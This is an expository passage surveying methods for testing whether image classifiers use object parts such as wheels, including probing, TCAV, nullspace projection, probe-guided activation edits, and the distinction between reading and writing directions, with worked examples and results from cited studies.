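A trained network can encode a property that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed this for language in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and chose the training sentences so that a grammatical property, such as verb tense, could not help with the answer. Probes could still read the property from the networks' activations. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with rather than from the training task. In artificial tasks, probes predicted a property well above chance even when it varied at random in the training data.

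Hermann and Lampinen found similar behaviour in image networks with irrelevant colours and textures. A second model may be able to decode a wheel from a network simply because the network's filters for edges and curves, which help with many other objects, also describe circles.

Interventions test whether the network uses the wheel information. Let u_k(h) be the score for class k that the upper layers compute from the activations h. If an intervention turns h into h′, its effect on the class score is u_k(h′) − u_k(h). Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues intervened by setting a whole filter to zero, but this also removes the filter's response to everything other than wheels. Three other kinds of intervention are meant to change only the part.

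### Sensitivity along a concept vector

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) estimates how a class score would respond to slightly more of a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They train a linear probe to separate images of the concept from random images, and use its weights v as the concept vector. The sensitivity for an image x with activations h is the slope of the class score in the direction of v:

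$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{u_k(h+\epsilon v)-u_k(h)}{\epsilon}=\nabla u_k(h)\cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, X_k, for which this slope is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_k(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score of 0.9 for "wheel" and "bicycle" would mean that a small step along the wheel vector raises the bicycle score in 90% of bicycle photographs. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images and discard results that a statistical test cannot distinguish from chance. In their best-known example, steps along a vector for stripes raise the score for "zebra".

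"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tested TCAV on networks trained on photographs with class names written on them, sometimes the wrong ones. As a result, some networks learned to rely on the caption and others on the picture. The networks' accuracy on photographs without captions showed which they relied on, and the TCAV scores for captions and pictures largely agreed with this result.

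The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. If the sensitivities for four bicycle photographs are 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and −2, the TCAV score is 0.75, although the average sensitivity is −0.485.

A high score can also come from a vector that points at something other than the part. For example, Net2Vec's mask vector for "wheel" was close to the one for "bicycle", so a step along it would probably raise the bicycle score even if the network ignored wheels.

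If TCAV finds no effect, the network may not use the part, but there are other explanations. TCAV measures the slope of the class score, which describes only a tiny step from the current activations. If one visible wheel is enough for the network, the slope may be near zero in a photograph that shows two, even if the score would fall sharply without both. The concept vector may also miss the direction in which the part affects the output.

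### Removing a direction

A more drastic intervention removes all variation along the probe's weights w:

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

Afterwards w·h′ is zero for every image, so the probe always gives the same output. Another probe may still detect the concept along a different direction. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) therefore trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats.

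If removing a direction changes the output, the direction mattered, but it may not be specific to wheels. Removing any direction of similar importance might do the same damage. A good test also removes random directions and checks that the network can still do tasks that don't depend on wheels. If the output stays the same, the network may not use the concept, or it may read it from the remaining directions.

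Lovering and Pavlick encountered this ambiguity in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022). They made artificial images of 18 classes, each a combination of a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a stroke (clean or fuzzy). One class, called "dax", has clean ovals in a horizontal row. These properties make up a class in a known way, roughly as parts make up an object, though they aren't parts themselves.

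The tests covered five image networks, three pretrained and two trained from scratch. For each network, one linear classifier predicted the class from the final activations, and separate linear probes predicted the layout, shape and stroke. The criteria for the four tests come from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what a concept has to be.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Change one property of an image and keep the rest the same | About 98% of class predictions correct |
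| Reusable | Train a probe for a property on some classes and test it on others | Around 75% correct with the narrowest training set, higher with more classes |
| Modular | Remove one property with INLP and probe for all three | Mostly passed: the removed property fell to near chance and the others stayed high |
| Causal | Remove one property and predict the class | Failed by all five networks |

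The grounded test became harder when each class had its own colour in 99% of the training images. The pretrained networks still classified about 75% of images correctly when colour no longer matched the class, compared with 5.6% for guessing. They had evidently learned more than colour, although relying on colour caused many errors.

In the modular test, removing the layout sometimes also damaged the reading of shape or stroke, mainly when the probes had been trained on only one class per layout. Probes trained on more classes separated the properties better.

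In the causal test, a classifier without layout information should still have been able to tell ovals from rectangles. It would have had to guess their layout, such as a row or a ring, and would have been right a third of the time. Instead, the classifiers stayed far above chance on the property that INLP had removed. Further rounds of INLP lowered their accuracy, but on all three properties at once.

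Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the class predictions relied on a different part of the representation from the one the probes read. They suggest that the networks might represent "oval and horizontal" as a separate unit alongside "oval" and "horizontal". A simpler possibility is that several directions encoded the layout. The main results come from a single round of INLP, which would not have removed all of them.

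Lovering and Pavlick trained the class predictor, a linear classifier, on the frozen activations. For the pretrained networks, the test therefore compares two added models that read the same layer. It does not show that the networks' own classification of photographs ignores such properties.

### Editing activations until the decoder changes its answer

Removing the information along a direction may produce activations unlike any that the upper layers received in training. One can instead edit the activations to encode "wheel" rather than "no wheel", so that they resemble those from a different photograph.

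De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2023) proposed edits of this kind for the concepts they had decoded from their train classifiers. They look for neurons that are sensitive to a concept and change their activations to make the network respond as if the concept were present or absent. The trains suit this test because the expected outcome follows from the definitions of the types. Suppose a train is Type A only because it is a war train. Editing out its reinforced car should then change the Type A network's output, while editing its open roofs should not. If removing the reinforced car doesn't change the output, the edited neurons may respond to the car even though the output doesn't depend on them.

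Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, used the decoder itself to guide the edit. Let p be the probe, s′ the property that it should report and L its loss. Starting from the original activations, they take many small steps that lower the loss:

$$h'\leftarrow h'-\delta\,\nabla_{h'}L\big(p(h'),s'\big).$$

The probe can be non-linear because the method only needs its gradient. With a linear probe, every step goes along the probe's weights, but if the probe has hidden units, the direction can change as the activations change.

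In their image experiment, Tucker and colleagues used a six-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A probe predicted from the third layer's activations whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle. They then edited these activations for test images towards the true answer and used the remaining layers to classify the images. Without further training of the classifier, accuracy rose from about 51% to 53%, and to 54% when the probe was trained with dropout.

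The gain is small, but the edit could correct only some errors. Adding the information that the picture shows an animal can help when the network classifies a bird as an aeroplane, but not when it classifies a cat as a dog. The improvement is evidence that later layers respond to the edited information, though "animal" describes the whole object and not a part.

A two-layer probe worked much better than a linear one, while a three-layer probe brought a smaller benefit. Accuracy was also higher with 600 gradient steps than with 400 or 200. The strength of a measured effect therefore depends on the probe and on how far the edit goes, so a network could appear not to use a property because the researcher stopped the edit too early.

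Tucker and colleagues added dropout to the probe's training because a network may store the same property more than once. Suppose two neurons both have the value 1 when a wheel is present and 0 when it is absent. The upper layers use only the second neuron, but the probe has learned to use only the first. Lowering the first neuron to 0 changes the probe's prediction to "no wheel" but leaves the network's output the same. Dropout randomly hides neurons during training, which encourages the probe to use both. An edit that follows the probe's gradient then changes both neurons, which changes the output.

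In this example the probe is perfectly accurate and the network does use wheels, but the intervention doesn't reveal this use. An accurate probe's weights are good for reading the part but may be a poor direction for changing it.

### Reading and writing directions

Two activations are enough to show the difference. Let s be the strength of a part signal, such as a wheel, and d a distractor, such as overall brightness, that varies independently of it. Suppose

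$$a_1=s+d,\qquad a_2=d.$$

The readout a₁ − a₂ recovers the wheel signal s exactly, so the reading direction is (1, −1). The negative weight only cancels the distractor. But when s grows by 1, a₁ grows by 1 and a₂ stays the same, so the network writes s along (1, 0).

For example, an image with s = 1 and d = 3 has activations (4, 3). The table shows what would happen to two possible outputs of the next layer if the part were removed in each of the two ways.

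| | Activations | Readout a₁ − a₂ | Output a₁ + a₂ | Output a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Removal along (1, 0) | (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Removal along (1, −1) | (3.5, 3.5) | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

The output a₁ + a₂ equals s + 2d, so it depends on the wheel. Removing the wheel along the writing direction correctly lowers this output from 7 to 6. Removing it along the reading direction leaves the output at 7, which wrongly suggests that the output doesn't depend on the wheel. Removal along the reading direction also raises the output a₂ to 3.5, even though a₂ doesn't depend on the wheel. After either removal, the probe no longer detects the wheel.

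TCAV has the same problem when it uses the probe's weights as the concept vector. The gradient of a₁ + a₂ is (1, 1), and its dot product with the probe's weights, (1, −1), is 0.

Once a decoder has recovered the signal, there is a simple way to estimate the writing direction. Measure how each activation varies with the decoder's output z = w·h:

$$\hat s=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(h,z)}{\operatorname{var}(z)}.$$

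In the example, z equals s, and the formula gives (1, 0). The formula also solves the problem of duplicated neurons. Both neurons vary with z even if the probe reads only one, so the estimate is (1, 1).

The estimate depends on s and d being independent. If the distractor is road, which tends to appear with wheels, d also varies with z. If d rises by half a unit on average for every unit of s, the formula gives the direction (1.5, 0.5). An edit along that direction would remove some road as well as the wheel.

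Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn both directions for many concepts at once, without concept labels. Their method combines four ideas:

1. Learn a set of linear detectors, each with weights w and a threshold b, so that most positions on the map activate at least one detector but only a few.
2. Estimate each writing direction ŝ with the covariance formula, using only positions where the detector fires. This reduces the bias from concepts that exclude each other, such as car and tree.
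3. Push each detector's weights to be perpendicular to the writing directions of the other concepts, so that it does not respond to them.
4. Shift the activations to a point where every detector is undecided, and adjust the directions until the network's class prediction there is as uncertain as possible.

The last step links the directions to the network's output. It also relies on the assumption that a network without clear evidence for any concept should have no preferred class, but a network could instead have a default answer.

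On artificial data with known directions, the method recovered both the detectors and the writing directions almost perfectly. Doumanoglou and colleagues then applied it to the last convolutional layer of five networks, including VGG-16 and Inception v3. They named the detectors afterwards with Network Dissection. These are the results for a ResNet-18 trained on scenes:

| Directions | Detectors labelled as parts | Different parts | Different concepts of all kinds |
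|---|---|---|---|
| 512 single filters | 11 | 8 | 204 |
| 384 learned pairs | 9 | 6 | 194 |
| 448 learned pairs | 5 | 5 | 223 |
| 512 learned pairs | 11 | 11 | 269 |

When there are as many learned directions as filters, the directions cover more concepts overall, but the evidence that they cover more parts is weak. The number of different parts goes from 6 to 5 to 11 as the number of pairs grows, so the lead of 11 over the filters' 8 could easily be due to the number of pairs chosen. The low counts are less surprising for a scene classifier, since other scene-trained networks also had few part units.

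For ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, the researchers tested whether each detector direction w belongs with its paired writing direction ŝ. They took images containing a concept, altered the pixels to make the detector respond more strongly, and recorded how the activations moved. About 90% of the writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. This supports the estimate of how the network writes whatever the detector responds to, but it doesn't show that the detector's label is correct.

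In their clearest intervention, the researchers trained a small network to tell bishops, knights and rooks apart in pictures of chess pieces, with the word "rook" added as a watermark in the corner of half the rook images. The network learned this shortcut and classified every watermarked test image as a rook. Its accuracy was 93% on clean images and 34% on watermarked ones.

One of the learned detectors found the watermark, with an IoU of 0.85. Wherever this detector fired, Doumanoglou and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of a chosen direction from the activations:

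| Direction subtracted | Accuracy on watermarked images |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Writing direction ŝ | 65% |
| Reading direction w | 34% |
| Random directions, 10 trials | 34% in nine trials, 49% in one |

The network used the watermark, and the detector could find it, but an edit along the reading direction had no effect. This is the same false null as in the two-activation example, but in a trained network. The comparison might not be perfectly fair, because both directions had the same multiplier, so a shorter vector would have produced a smaller step.

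The edit along ŝ recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so it did not completely remove the watermark's influence. On clean images, the edit had little effect on overall accuracy, which was 92% afterwards, but the share of rooks the network recognised fell from 92% to 82%.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also edited a photograph that the ResNet-18 classified as a driveway with 69% confidence. Removing the road lowered its confidence to 30.5%, and writing "building" in the road's place changed the classification to an apartment building. Removing the building instead left the confidence almost unchanged, at 70.4%, but writing "airplane" in its place changed the classification to a runway. These edits changed whole objects in one photograph, so they don't show whether the network uses parts. A similar test could do so by, for example, writing "wheel" onto a car whose wheels are hidden.

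### From parts to objects in later layers

A network could also use parts by combining them into larger features before it classifies the object. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the weights of a car-detecting unit in the middle of GoogLeNet back to units in the preceding layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows raise the car unit's activation at the top of its receptive field and lower it at the bottom, and wheels have the opposite effect.

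An example with invented weights shows how this detects an arrangement of parts. A window contributes 1.5 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and a wheel contributes 2 at the bottom and −1 at the top. An upright car gives 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into zero.

This is better evidence than a correlation between the wheel unit and the car unit, because the weights are part of the calculation that produces the car unit's activation. The names "wheel" and "car" are less certain, because Olah and colleagues identified the units from images that activate them strongly. The weights also do not establish how much of the car unit's response to real photographs comes from wheels. Setting the wheel unit to zero on photographs of cars would measure that directly.

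Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over units in the next layer that respond mainly to dogs. A method that follows one unit at a time would lose track of the car feature there, so later methods look for combinations of units.

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), do this without concept labels. For one object class, they divide images into regions with similar activations at each layer and cluster the regions into concepts. They then connect concepts in different layers with a version of TCAV. Let v be the vector of an earlier concept, q the centre of a later one and f the layers between them. The sensitivity is

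$$S(x)=-\nabla_h\|f(h)-q\|\cdot v.$$

A positive value means that a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activations closer to q. (The published formula lacks the minus sign needed to match the paper's description of a positive score.) The strength of a connection is the share of the later concept's image regions that have a positive value.

For tow trucks in VGG-16, the method found one concept for wheels and another for asphalt at the eighth convolutional layer. Both connect to a concept at the ninth layer that shows wheels on the road. A network might build a larger feature from a part and its surroundings in this way, but a later "wheel" concept can also come to depend partly on road.

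The connections are gradients, so they predict the effect of a tiny change rather than measure the effect of removing wheels. They also use the weights of a linear classifier, a reading direction, as v. To validate the connections, Kowal and colleagues compared the average strength of the paths from a concept to the class with the class scores for image regions that show the concept, and found a positive correlation. This supports using the connections as a guide to which concepts go with a class, but it does not test whether wheels at layer 8 produce "wheel on the road" at layer 9.

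In a separate experiment, they did change the activations. For 50 ImageNet classes, they suppressed one randomly chosen concept at each of four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. This is a measured causal effect, but random directions may be too weak a control. In networks with ReLUs, activations are never negative, so the centres of most concepts share a large component that reflects the average activation. Subtracting any of these centres weakens the whole signal. Concepts taken from other classes would be a stricter control.

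Kowal and colleagues also used the method to examine a tricycle that a ResNet-50 had classified as a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebar regions were closest to tricycle concepts, while the background and the folding hood were closest to rickshaw concepts. The hood may therefore have caused the error. A researcher could test this by editing the hood's activations and checking whether the classification changes to "tricycle".

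In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) use correlations to link concepts across layers. They trained a five-layer network to separate carnivores from herbivores, with labels for 49 concepts, including colours, body parts and the names of ten animals. For every filter, they created an image of the pattern it had learned, blended that image into each photograph and ran the result through the network. An added attention module then scored each concept. If the scores for "furry" at one filter and "tail" at a filter in the next layer rise and fall together across photographs, the method draws a pathway from "furry" to "tail".

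For seals, the pathways run from "black" and "furry" to "tail" and "claw", then to "muscle" and "seal". All of these concepts could score higher whenever the photograph shows a seal, even if no filter for claws contributed to a filter for seals. The correlation is also symmetric, so the direction of each pathway comes only from the order of the layers. One pathway includes "quadrupedal", which Mu and colleagues attribute to the seal's four limbs and posture. The correlation alone cannot show whether that explanation is right or the association is accidental.

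The researchers tested the pathways by setting the weights between connected filters to zero. In a second network, which sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing, after they removed around 30% of the connections this way. When they instead removed nearly 95% of the connections without a pathway, accuracy was still about 60%. That is only about 10 points above guessing, but the difference at 30% is a real effect of the intervention.

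The result for animals is less clear. Removing the pathways did not cause the steepest decline, though accuracy eventually fell to 40%, compared with about 60% for the other ways of pruning. The two classes are split 60 to 40, so a network that always gave the rarer answer would also score 40%, though Mu and colleagues take a score worse than guessing as a sign that the pathways are critical. Because the pruning removed many pathways together, it does not show how much "claw" contributes to "seal".

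Lovering and Pavlick show that similar layer profiles can suggest a connection that individual images do not support. They trained new probes at every layer for the three properties and for the class. The class became readable only after its properties had, and in most networks the class probe's accuracy at each layer was close to that expected from combining the three property probes. If the class depended on those properties, the probes should also fail on the same images and in the same way. For example, when a property probe mistakes an oval for a rectangle, the class probe should make the same mistake. In most networks, the two sets of predictions had little in common until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick consider this inconclusive, because two probes that both have to guess can disagree even when they read the same uncertain information.
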